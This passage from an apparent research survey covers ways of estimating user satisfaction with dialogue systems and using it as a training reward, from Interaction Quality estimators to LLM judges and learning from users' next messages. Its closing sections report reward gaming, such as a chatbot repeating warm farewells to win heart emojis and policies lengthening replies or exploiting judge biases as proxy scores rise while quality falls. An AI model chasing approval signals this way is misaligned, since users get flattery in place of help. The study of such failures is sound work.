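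Features from the speech recogniser accounted for most of the performance, reaching 60.5 per cent by themselves. Adding the caller's emotion hardly helped. Dialogue acts alone reached 26.9 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This is discouraging for listening agents, because NTT's agent had only dialogue acts to use.

Schmitt and colleagues also tried a linear formula in the style of PARADISE, which reached a recall of 45.5 per cent. One of its weights implied that quality falls as the system understands more utterances, and they took this as a sign that the relationship isn't linear. The gap in recall is better evidence for that. The weight is weak evidence because the number of understood utterances rises with the length of the call, and regression has trouble separating inputs that rise together.

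### Inputs that don't depend on the subject

Some of the 2011 features were specific to the bus service, such as the words the recogniser heard. The 2017 estimator dropped these and kept 16 inputs. Five describe the current exchange:

- whether the recogniser understood the user, rejected the utterance or heard nothing
- how confident the recogniser was
- whether the system repeated its previous question
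- whether the system made a statement or asked a question
- whether the system was confirming something

The other 11 are counts, rates and averages over the last three exchanges or the whole call. A restaurant or hotel system can supply all 16, and none requires knowing what the caller wants. But without that knowledge, the estimator cannot detect whether the caller got the right answer.

### Recurrent networks and an inflated test

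Counts over the last three exchanges reflect a designer's guess about how much history matters. A recurrent neural network reads the exchanges in order and carries information forward, so it can learn from the data how much history to use. Rach, Minker and Ultes (2017), in *Interaction Quality Estimation Using Long Short-Term Memories*, trained one without any hand-made summaries of earlier exchanges. Its recall was 0.548, compared with 0.549 for a support vector machine that had 25 such summaries. Its predictions were within one point of the raters' score 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the support vector machine.

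*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2019) tried networks that read the call so far both forwards and backwards, and added an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each exchange. In the usual test, these networks reached a recall of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.69 for human raters on the same task.

This was too good to be true. Each training example consisted of a call from its beginning up to some exchange, and the usual test divided the examples at random. The network might therefore train on the first 19 exchanges of a call and then face the first 20 as a test. It could do well by memorising the call. Ultes repeated the test with whole calls held out:

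| Estimator | Recall, examples divided at random | Recall, whole calls held out | Within one point, whole calls held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with 16 inputs | 0.55 | 0.44 | 86% |
| Rach and colleagues' network | 0.55 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Two-way network with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 | 94% |

The new network was still the best, but every estimator got worse. Ultes describes the random division as the usual practice in earlier work, so the 61.6 per cent from 2011 is probably too high as well.

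In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) extended the idea beyond telephone enquiries with a model that jointly predicts satisfaction for single turns and whole conversations.

### From a predicted score to a reward

The 2017 reward combines the length of the call with the estimated Interaction Quality at its end:

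R = −T + 5(iq − 1)

T is the number of turns and iq is the estimated score, from 1 to 5. A score of 5 adds 20 points and a score of 1 adds nothing, which matches the usual reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn.

Ultes and colleagues print two successful calls to their restaurant system. In the first, a caller asks for an expensive European restaurant, and the system repeats its greeting and then asks about the price range three times. The second caller has to confirm twice that the food should be international, but the call otherwise moves along. The two rewards treat these calls very differently:

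| | Repetitive call | Smoother call |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7 | 6 |
| Estimated quality | 1 | 4 |
| Success reward | −7 + 20 = 13 | −6 + 20 = 14 |
| Quality reward | −7 + 5 × 0 = −7 | −6 + 5 × 3 = 9 |

The two calls differ by one point under the success reward and by 16 under the quality reward. Training a policy on the success reward therefore does little to discourage the first kind of call, provided the caller is patient enough to finish it.

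The formula has some questionable features. It treats the steps on the scale as equal, each worth five turns. It probably also counts length twice, because the number of exchanges is one of the estimator's inputs. An estimate that is one point off changes the reward as much as five extra turns would, in calls that often last only six or seven, though Ultes and colleagues argue that such an error has little impact. And a smooth four-turn call with an estimated quality of 5 gets a reward of 16 even if the system recommended the wrong restaurant, while the success reward for that call would be −4.

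### Results with simulated callers

The first simulation, in Ultes, Miehle and Minker's *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, was limited to the bus service and used a simpler reward, which gave 20 points if the estimated quality was at least 4. After 1,000 training calls, policies trained on quality succeeded 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for policies trained on success, but the difference was not statistically significant. Estimated quality averaged 2.0 for the policies trained on quality and 1.5 for those trained on success, so even the better policies can have received the 20 points on at most a third of their calls.

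Next came the transfer to other subjects. The estimator learned only from bus calls, and Ultes and colleagues used it to train policies for restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, and for laptops. They also varied how often the system misunderstood the simulated caller. Averaged over the five subjects, the results were:

| Misunderstandings | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Estimated quality, trained on success | Estimated quality, trained on quality |
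|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 94% | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| 15% | 71% | 69% | 2.69 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 58% | 53% | 2.41 | 2.84 |

Without noise, policies trained on the estimator's predictions succeeded as often as policies trained on task success. The estimator had been trained without any restaurant or laptop dialogues and had no information about what the callers wanted. The policies trained on its predictions also produced shorter calls at every noise level, by about one turn at 15 per cent noise.

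As misunderstandings increased, the policy trained with the quality reward fell slightly behind on task success. Ultes and colleagues suggest that satisfaction is a weaker guide in noisy calls, because a successful call full of misunderstandings may be almost as unsatisfying as a failed one. Reaching the goal then adds less to the reward.

Ultes repeated the experiment in 2019 with both the support vector machine and the new network as sources of reward:

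| Misunderstandings | Success, trained on success | Success, support vector machine | Success, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 15% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| 30% | 83% | 81% | 82% |

The network's policies were slightly more robust to noise and needed about half a turn less per call than the support vector machine's. However, in the 2017 and 2019 transfer experiments, wherever the success reward and a quality reward differed in task success by a statistically significant amount, the success reward did better. Training on the quality reward therefore seems to result in slightly fewer completed tasks.

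The simulator mattered more than the reward. At a nominal misunderstanding rate of 30 per cent, policies trained with success as the reward had a success rate of 58 per cent in 2017 and 83 per cent in 2019, on the same five subjects. Changing the reward never changed the average by more than about five points.

### When the estimator marks its own work

Policies trained on quality had higher estimated quality in all these experiments. But the same estimator supplied both the reward and the final score, so the gain is hard to interpret.

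Suppose that q is the score human raters would give and e is the estimator's error, so that the estimate is q + e. Training raises the estimate, and it can do so by raising either part:

gain in estimated quality = gain in q + gain in e

Training a policy on success doesn't particularly reward it for raising e, so the comparison tends to favour the policy trained on quality. Some gain would probably appear even if human raters heard no difference between the two.

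The 2019 results give an idea of how large the error could be, because both estimators scored the policies trained on success:

| Misunderstandings | Support vector machine: trained on success | Support vector machine: trained on its own scores | Network: trained on success | Network: trained on its own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.23 | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| 15% | 2.76 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 3.20 |
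| 30% | 2.49 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

At 30 per cent, the two estimators differ by 0.29 on policies that neither was used to train. The reported gains, 0.31 and 0.19, are about the same size as this difference in baseline scores, so estimator error could produce gains this large. The gains may still be real, since an estimator could score every policy too low and still rank them correctly.

Ultes could have checked this with little extra work by having each estimator score the policies that the other had trained. This would be only a partial check, because both estimators learned from the same 200 calls and could share the same mistakes. It would be better to have human raters score a sample of the new calls. Task success avoids the problem because the simulator knows the caller's goal, so the success figures are the more trustworthy part of these experiments.

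### Results with real callers

Ultes and colleagues also trained restaurant policies on calls from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared three rewards: success, estimated Interaction Quality, and the caller's own answer to "How satisfied are you with the interaction?" on a six-point scale. For the success reward, they kept only calls where the caller's report agreed with an objective check.

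All three rewards led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on estimated quality than with those trained on success. This is better evidence than the simulated gains, because the callers' scores weren't used to train either set of policies. But the researchers trained only two policies for each reward, and they don't report a significance test for the difference.

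The policies trained on callers' own satisfaction also did well, with slightly higher satisfaction scores. This experiment comes close to comparing outsiders' scores with users' scores as training signals, which the experiments with NTT's listening agent never did. It gives no evidence that outsiders' scores train a better policy because they are more consistent. Their advantage here was that nobody had to question the callers. The comparison slightly favors the callers' scores, since the other policies were trained on estimates of outsiders' scores from an estimator trained on a different service, and the final measure was the same question used to train the policies on callers' satisfaction.

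Ultes and Maier (2021) present the improved estimator, the simulated transfer and a test with real callers together in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*. They too report similar success rates and higher estimated satisfaction.

### An estimator that reads the words

The 16 inputs depend on a speech recogniser that outputs confidence scores. Commercial recognisers often return only their best transcription, and text chatbots have no recogniser at all. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, therefore trained an estimator on the words. One recurrent layer processes the words of each turn, and another processes the sequence of turns. On whole calls held out from training, its recall was 0.55, about the same as the 0.54 that Ultes had reported, although it used 400 scored calls and Ultes used 200.

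Rojas-Barahona put this estimator into PyDial, a POMDP dialogue framework that Ultes had also used, where it provided the reward at the end of each call. The test used simulated calls to the bus service without any noise. In the easier version, a trip had four details, such as origin and time. The harder version added the neighbourhoods of the two stops:

| Task | Reward | Success | Average turns |
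|---|---|---|---|
| Bus trips, four details | success | 99% | 6.5 |
| Bus trips, four details | estimated quality | 99% | 6.3 |
| Bus trips, six details | success | 81% | 11 |
| Bus trips, six details | estimated quality | 97% | 8.9 |
| Cambridge restaurants | success | 99% | – |
| Cambridge restaurants | estimated quality | 44% | – |

The gain on the harder bus task is more convincing than a gain in estimated quality, because the simulator checked success independently of the estimator. Surprisingly, though, a reward based on quality led to more successful calls than a reward for success, possibly because the success bonus is all or nothing. Early in training, when most calls fail, the bonus does little to distinguish near misses from other failures, while a quality score can give partial credit. If so, the success reward might work as well with more than 1,000 training calls. The result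 also comes from only three runs.

The restaurant result shows a drawback of using words as the estimator's input. The estimator was trained on real conversations about buses, and its scores were unreliable for conversations about food. Rojas-Barahona calls this unsurprising and notes that the older inputs transfer better because they don't depend on the topic.

### Asking users only when the model is unsure

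Su and colleagues, whose restaurant system learned its reward from callers' answers, object that estimators like these depend on expert ratings, which are hard to obtain. (The disagreement is between methods more than people, since Su and Ultes are co-authors on both papers.)

Their method first compresses each call into a list of 64 numbers. A recurrent network learns to do this by reconstructing calls from the compressed version, which requires many recordings but no scores. From these numbers, the Gaussian process produces an average μ and a variance σ², which measures its uncertainty. The probability that the user would report success is

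p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. After an initial period with more questions, the system asks the user only if p is between 0.15 and 0.85.

Suppose μ is 1.5 for two calls. If the first resembles many earlier calls and σ² is 0.25, p is 0.91 and the system accepts the prediction. If the second is unlike any earlier call and σ² is 3, p is 0.77 and the system asks for a rating. As the model learns from more calls, fewer fall into the uncertain range.

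Ultes and colleagues concede that Interaction Quality labels take more effort to collect than success labels. They argue that 200 labelled calls were enough to train an estimator that worked across several dialogue domains, whereas a neural network that predicts success typically needs about 1,000. That comparison slightly overstates their method's advantage, because Su's group had trained such a network on 1,000 simulated calls, which a program could label.

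Three raters each listened to 200 calls, making 600 hearings, whereas Su's system collected about 150 answers for each new policy. If a hearing and an answer took the same effort, using the outsiders' scores would save effort from the fifth policy onwards. In practice a hearing takes more effort, since the rater scores every exchange, but other developers can reuse the existing scored bus calls. Su's method needs new answers for each service. Its description of a call also includes the items that callers can ask about, such as type of food, so the compression network would need retraining for a new subject.

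Studies have only shown that the predictor can be reused for services that work in much the same way, where the system collects a few details and looks something up. A text-based listening agent has no speech recogniser to reject an utterance and few details to confirm, so most of the 16 inputs would be missing or uninformative. Developers would need new inputs and newly scored chats.

The two methods also reward different things. Su's system bases its reward on whether callers found the information they wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that a reward focused on success may be too simple for many commercial uses. Ultes and colleagues suggest combining success and satisfaction in one reward, which might help in noisy calls. They also propose active learning for Interaction Quality, so that raters would score only the calls that are hard to estimate automatically.

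## Language models as the outside observer

Most of the estimators in the previous section used counts and recogniser confidence because they could not read a conversation. A large language model can read the whole transcript and follow written instructions, much as a human rater does. The researcher supplies the transcript, specifies whose satisfaction to judge, and usually adds a rubric (a list of things to look for). The model returns a score or a label such as "satisfied", sometimes with written reasons.

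A researcher can write the rubric by hand, but then has to guess how users of a particular system show that they are pleased or annoyed. The alternative is to learn the rubric from conversations that already have satisfaction labels.

### Learning a rubric from labelled conversations

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, did this with a method called SPUR. It uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in three steps:

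1. GPT-4 reads a conversation and its label, such as a thumbs-up from the user. It lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction, or dissatisfaction if the label is negative. The reasons have to come from the transcript and cannot mention the thumb.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons into a rubric of ten items, working through them in batches of 100. Each batch includes the rubric from the previous batch, so the final version draws on all of them. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction get separate rubrics.
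3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 items applies. If an item applies, it gets 1 to 10 points for how strongly that behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. Otherwise it gets 0.

The conversation's score is the total for the satisfaction items minus the total for the dissatisfaction items.

For Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, the satisfaction items included thanking the assistant, asking follow-up questions and showing no frustration. The dissatisfaction items included repeating a request, pointing out an error that the assistant doesn't acknowledge, and ending abruptly. Suppose a user repeats a question (6 dissatisfaction points), points out an error (8), then gets the right answer and types "Great, thanks!" Gratitude and positive feedback are separate items, so that remark might earn 7 points for one and 6 for the other,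 giving a score of 13 − 14 = −1. If the rubric combined the two items, the score would be about −7, so the result depends partly on how finely the rubric divides similar behaviour.

In SPUR, Lin and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to evaluate the user's messages and to use the assistant's replies only as context. NTT's rater imagined how she would have felt, whereas SPUR's scores are based on signs of how the user felt. SPUR will work less well for users who give few signs. A bored user who politely keeps typing "Absolutely!" can gain points for showing no frustration, and a satisfied user who leaves after getting an answer can lose points for ending abruptly.

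The researchers tested SPUR on Copilot and on three collections of task-oriented dialogues: MWOZ and SGD, which involve bookings and enquiries, and ReDial, which involves film recommendations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many cases of a label a method finds with how often it is right when it uses that label:

| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
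| GPT-4 with general instructions | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two labelled examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| Regression on a numerical summary of the text | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

The learned rubric helped on every dataset, though hardly at all on SGD. On Copilot, its lead over simple regression is also small, and both methods learned from only about 400 conversations. GPT-4 did worse with two labelled examples than with none, which the researchers attribute to the model relying too heavily on patterns in those examples.

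Rubrics don't transfer very well between systems. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot rubric with one learned from the target dataset, F1 rose by 20.8 per cent on MWOZ and by more than 9 per cent on the other two datasets. The MWOZ rubric included failed bookings and false confirmations, which have no close equivalent in general chat.

### Making the scores cheaper

Having GPT-4 make twenty judgements about each conversation is expensive for a service with billions of them. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 label a set of conversations for one rubric item at a time, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. They deployed classifiers for gratitude and negative feedback for a week. Users gave more negative feedback and less positive feedback in their words than through the thumb buttons, so a developer who relied on the buttons would have thought users were more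 satisfied than their words suggested.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, removed the large model from the scoring stage. In their method, PRAISE, GPT-4 proposes criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and a second model writes five example user messages for each one. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, then measures how similar a real message is to these examples. Logistic regression learns a weight for each similarity score, and PRAISE keeps the criteria that improve its predictions on held-out conversations.

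PRAISE classifies each user message as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. It reached F1 scores of 57.3 on MWOZ, 63.2 on SGD and 63.9 on ReDial, compared with 36.4, 32.1 and 42.3 for SPUR. SPUR is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it scores whole conversations and has no neutral label. ASAP, the best earlier neural network, is a fairer comparison, and PRAISE beat it by 0.7 to 3.9 points.

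PRAISE's explanations show how it labels satisfaction. In one example, the assistant says the requested dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. PRAISE labels this message as satisfied, mainly because of the thanks, although the user has just failed to get a booking.

### Whose satisfaction the model predicts

Papers use "satisfaction" for at least three different targets: the user's own score, the scores of human outsiders, and the output of another model. Lin's table mixes the first two, because Copilot's labels are users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while annotators who had not taken part in the conversations labelled the other three datasets. Matching outsiders' scores shows that a model can replace human raters, but the model will also miss whatever those raters miss about the user. If the target is another model's output, a good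 match may only mean that the two models have similar biases.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, sampled 378 multi-turn programming conversations from two public collections and had a DeepSeek model score the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. Reviewers checked 20 per cent of the samples by hand and agreed with the model in over 87 per cent of cases. They treated words such as "no" and "don't" in the user's next message as signs of dissatisfaction, and thanks as a sign of satisfaction. The users gave no scores, so the 87 per cent measures the model's agreement with outside reviewers and may not reflect how satisfied the users were.

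The same researchers also had student annotators give overall scores to 112 conversations, taking into account that people remember the end of an experience best. The annotators agreed more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to score these conversations higher than the annotators did, and SPUR's scores were biased too. The two checks used different models and annotators, so they aren't directly comparable, but the second is a reason not to assume that a model good at judging replies can also judge a whole conversation.

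### Learning one user's standard

The strongest evidence on matching users comes from the May 2026 *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*. Ninety people, many of them students, planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant in Chinese. They rated 6,474 of its replies from 1 to 5. To predict a person's ratings for one kind of task, the model could read that person's ratings for the other kinds, but not for that one.

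| How the model judges | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| User's score for the most similar past turn | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Written memory of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The method in the third row reuses an old score from the same person without judging the quality of the new reply, yet its correlation is nearly as high as the best method's. Much of the predictability of ratings therefore seems to come from personal habit, such as usually giving a 4. The memory helps more with detecting dissatisfied turns, where a habitual score is of little use.

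The memory records how often the person gave each score and what separated their 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. A final step adjusts the model's scores to match the person's usual distribution. In a test on 20 users, the model without the memory hardly ever detected that a user was unhappy, and its F1 for dissatisfied turns was 0.05. Adding the memory raised F1 to 0.35, and the adjustment raised it to 0.41.

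Even the best correlation in the table accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in ratings. The benchmark nevertheless uses this judge to compare new assistants. Each assistant writes a reply at the same 300 points in the old conversations, and the judge predicts how satisfied the original user would have been. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the top three, ranked above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No user rated these replies, so the ranking reflects predicted satisfaction. The researchers recommend this method for screening systems before a user study, which is sensible given the judge's accuracy.

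### Reading behaviour as well as words

A transcript omits user behavior such as clicks. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. Users rated each summary from 1 to 5, while software recorded how long they looked at it, which results they viewed or clicked, and what they searched for next. One dataset covers 554 searches in a laboratory, and the other covers 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine.

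These signals are ambiguous. If a user reads a linked page for a minute, the summary may have been inadequate, or it may have made them curious. The researchers' method, STaRS, therefore uses a language model to interpret each action in context and label it as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neither. The model predicts the overall rating only after this step.

For the larger collection, they trained the model by reinforcement learning. If ŷ is the predicted rating and y is the user's, the main reward is

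1 − |ŷ − y| / 4

A prediction of 4 when the user gave 2 earns 0.5. The model can earn this reward by guessing the rating without interpreting the actions correctly, so the researchers add a second reward for the labels. A stronger model produces several interpretations of each search, and the researchers keep those that lead to the user's actual rating. They take the majority label for each action and reward only labels for actions whose removal changes the predicted rating by at least one point.

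In the laboratory collection, STaRS reached a correlation of 0.41 with users' ratings without any training. The best judge given only the search and the summary reached 0.33 with the same language model, so most of the gain probably came from the behaviour and how the model reasoned about it. On the commercial data, the trained version reached 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the best older method that used behaviour. Its predictions were still off by 1.08 points on average.

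Reinforcement learning here trains only the observer, although a developer could use the predicted ratings to train the search engine to write better summaries. Search is also only loosely comparable to conversation. A chatbot has no list of results for users to click on, so the main observable behaviour is the user's next message.

### What the user writes next

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1 to 3 per cent of users give explicit feedback, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Many more reveal something about their satisfaction in their next message, by correcting a mistake, rephrasing a request or saying thanks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses explicit feedback instead, training on the heart emojis that users attach to replies. These are rare, but they are easy to interpret and correlate with whether users come back.

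Unlike an observer's opinion, a user's next message comes from the person whose satisfaction is in question and responds to a reply they received. But the user wrote it to get something done, so someone still has to work out what it implies about their satisfaction. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that the reply after a user's feedback will, on average, satisfy them more than the one before it. It notes that this can fail in a particular conversation because the model may misunderstand, the user may be moving on to the next part of the task, or the user's goal may change.

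*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging satisfaction from programmers' messages. "Great!" counts as satisfied, and a complaint about outdated code counts as unsatisfied. An apology in the assistant's next reply is also evidence that the user was unhappy. If the user pastes in a new error without comment, the label is "cannot judge", unless the assistant's last suggestion caused the error.

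Such rules are hard to apply automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. The human annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini chose the right label 55 per cent of the time. When it only had to detect whether a message contained feedback, it found 36 per cent of the messages that did.

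Sincere praise can also be a bad training signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the model for going along with something it should have refused. An observer with a rubric could mark down such a reply, but SPUR focuses on the user's messages and would probably reward it.

### Training on users' reactions

Wang and colleagues' DRIFT method trains a model on users' complaints, taken from conversations that GPT-4 had labelled with SPUR. Of these conversations, 12 per cent contained dissatisfaction and 5 per cent satisfaction. For each disliked reply, the model being trained reads the complaint and writes a new reply meant to be better. Training then raises the probability of the new reply relative to the old one. No one checks that the user would have preferred the new reply, so the method relies on the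 model understanding the complaint.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels or a separate judge. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model adds a few extra words after "YES", and the user complains. The researchers show the model this complaint and calculate how probable each word of its original answer would have been if it had known about it. The training signal for word yᵢ is

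Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ with the user's next message) / P(yᵢ without it) ]

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes that word less likely. Each word in a reply gets its own signal, whereas most satisfaction scores cover at least a whole turn. Under idealised assumptions about how users respond, the sum of the signals in a reply equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term.

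Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers. Its score also rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding questions. The researchers also used simulated users to test whether the method could adapt to individuals.

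Liu and colleagues had less success. They had a stronger model rewrite disliked replies to address the user's complaint, then trained on the rewrites. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Training a policy over several turns

These methods mostly improve one reply at a time. To learn a policy over several turns, a system usually talks to a simulated partner while a model scores it. *SocialRL* (2026) does this for role-played social tasks like those in Sotopia-RL. It rewards each finished utterance based on several social qualities, whose weights change with the stage of the conversation. The system learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

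Other multi-turn methods use similar techniques for different goals. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model judge scores each turn from 0 to 1 for staying in character. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) converts the outcome of a tutoring, writing or medical conversation into rewards for its individual turns. A consistent character or a good document may please the user, but neither reward measures satisfaction directly.

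The table shows who judged the results of the main experiments, including three described in earlier sections:

| Method | Source of the reward | Judge of the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo (Bo and colleagues) | a simulated user's feelings and progress | simulated users, and four people who read the conversations |
| MICA | a simulated user's unmet needs | simulated users and model scoring |
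| Sotopia-RL | GPT-4o's scores for social goals | GPT-4o and human annotators |
| DRIFT | dissatisfaction labels from GPT-4 | language models comparing or scoring answers |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | users' next messages | standard benchmarks, and simulated users for personalisation |

The first three trained over several turns. In all of them, the trained system talked to a simulated partner, and any human judges were outsiders. In NTT's small Wizard of Oz test, by contrast, users judged their own conversations. The newer studies show that training on model scores can raise model scores, and that outsiders sometimes agree that the system improved. They provide much less evidence about whether participants are satisfied.

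### Cost, coverage and bias

The main argument for using language models as observers is scale. NTT's raters scored about 1,260 chats, while the SPUR labels used for DRIFT cover 88,920 conversations. About 17 per cent of those conversations were labelled satisfied or dissatisfied, far more than the 1 to 3 per cent of users who press a feedback button. The rest received neither label, since conversations often contain no evidence of whether the user was satisfied.

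A model can also apply the same instructions to every conversation without fatigue. But its standard changes when the developer changes the model or the prompt, sometimes for no good reason. On Copilot, adding two examples to GPT-4's instructions lowered its F1 by 6.4 points. Even a constant standard may differ from the user's, as the weak results for general judges in the personalised benchmark show.

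Leniency is probably the most important bias for satisfaction, because a judge that rarely detects unhappy users provides little signal for improving the system. Shifting the scores to match each user's past average can partly correct it. In the 20-user test, this raised agreement with users' ratings from 0.28 to 0.34 on weighted kappa. Standard test sets may hide the leniency. *CAUSE*, a study of task-oriented dialogue, finds that they contain far more satisfied than dissatisfied users, and uses language models to write dissatisfied versions of existing dialogues to restore the balance.

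Model judges also tend to rate long answers higher. DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.0 points, but by only 3.0 after a statistical correction for length. An initial round of training on 491 pairs, in which a revised reply had satisfied a previously dissatisfied user, accounts for 2.3 of those 3.0 points, so the main stage of training on complaints added less than a point. On WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, the initial round added 0.5 points and the main stage added another 2.6.

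A judge can also rate a reply wrongly if its input doesn't show what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues had a strong model answer requests twice, once from scratch and once using the user's later complaint. A reward model preferred the answer that addressed the complaint 48 per cent of the time when its input included the complaint and 19 per cent when it didn't. A judge that compares two items directly may also favour whichever comes first, as some did with the CANDOR conversations.

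Human third-party raters have some of these weaknesses too. A modest bias may do little harm when a developer only wants to know which of two systems is better, but it matters more when the score becomes a reward. If a judge model gives longer answers higher scores, a policy trained on those scores can increase its reward by writing more, whether or not the user wants a longer answer.

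## What happens when a system is trained to please an observer

A satisfaction estimator can be accurate on recorded conversations and still make a poor reward. People in the recordings mostly thank a system because it helped them, so thanks are good evidence of satisfaction. Once a system is rewarded for thanks, it can get more of them by prompting users to give them, which makes thanks weaker evidence of satisfaction.

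Meta saw this happen when it trained a chatbot to attract heart emojis from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* first tested its predictor of hearts on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained this way. The predictor's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts. The researchers then made the predictor's scores part of the reward, and users left up to 28 per cent more hearts. But training too hard on hearts also made the chatbot repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly.

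The predictor was right that users would leave more hearts, but a heart became a less reliable sign of a useful reply. Training can also cause the predicted ratings to stop matching the ones people would actually give.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. To measure it, researchers need a trusted score at every stage of training, and having people provide those scores is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller "proxy" models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model's replies for a proxy model's score and tracked the gold score.

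They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

when the system generated n replies and used the one the proxy scored highest. Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. The score peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

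With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Under the formula from Gao's group, the reply with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is no better than the one with the highest score out of six. The group chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000.

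Random errors in a rating can't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of true quality and both follow a normal distribution, selecting for a higher rating still raises quality, and the expected gain is the gain in rating multiplied by the rating's reliability. For the NTT chats, the two outsiders' correlation of 0.211 would mean that a chat one rater scored a point above average was only about 0.21 points better by their shared judgement. Quality can fall only if the errors are of a kind that optimisation can exploit, such as a preference for long answers.

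Quality doesn't always rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks replies correctly, so choosing the top-scoring reply does no harm. A rater who is equally harsh on every reply is therefore less dangerous than one who overrates flattery. With other kinds of error, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

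The newest extension of Gao's result, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examined the effect of the amount of data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that range, √log M rises by only 40 per cent while M grows 500-fold. A formula using log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. Under either formula, collecting many more ratings of the same kind does little to raise the best achievable score.

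A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily give a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained small judges to copy a larger one's choices between pairs of stories. With training, one small judge, which reasoned before answering, improved from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent accuracy on stories written by people. A policy trained on that judge's choices reached an Elo rating of 803, based on pairwise comparisons by the larger judge, but fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the small judge was rated 542 at the same step.

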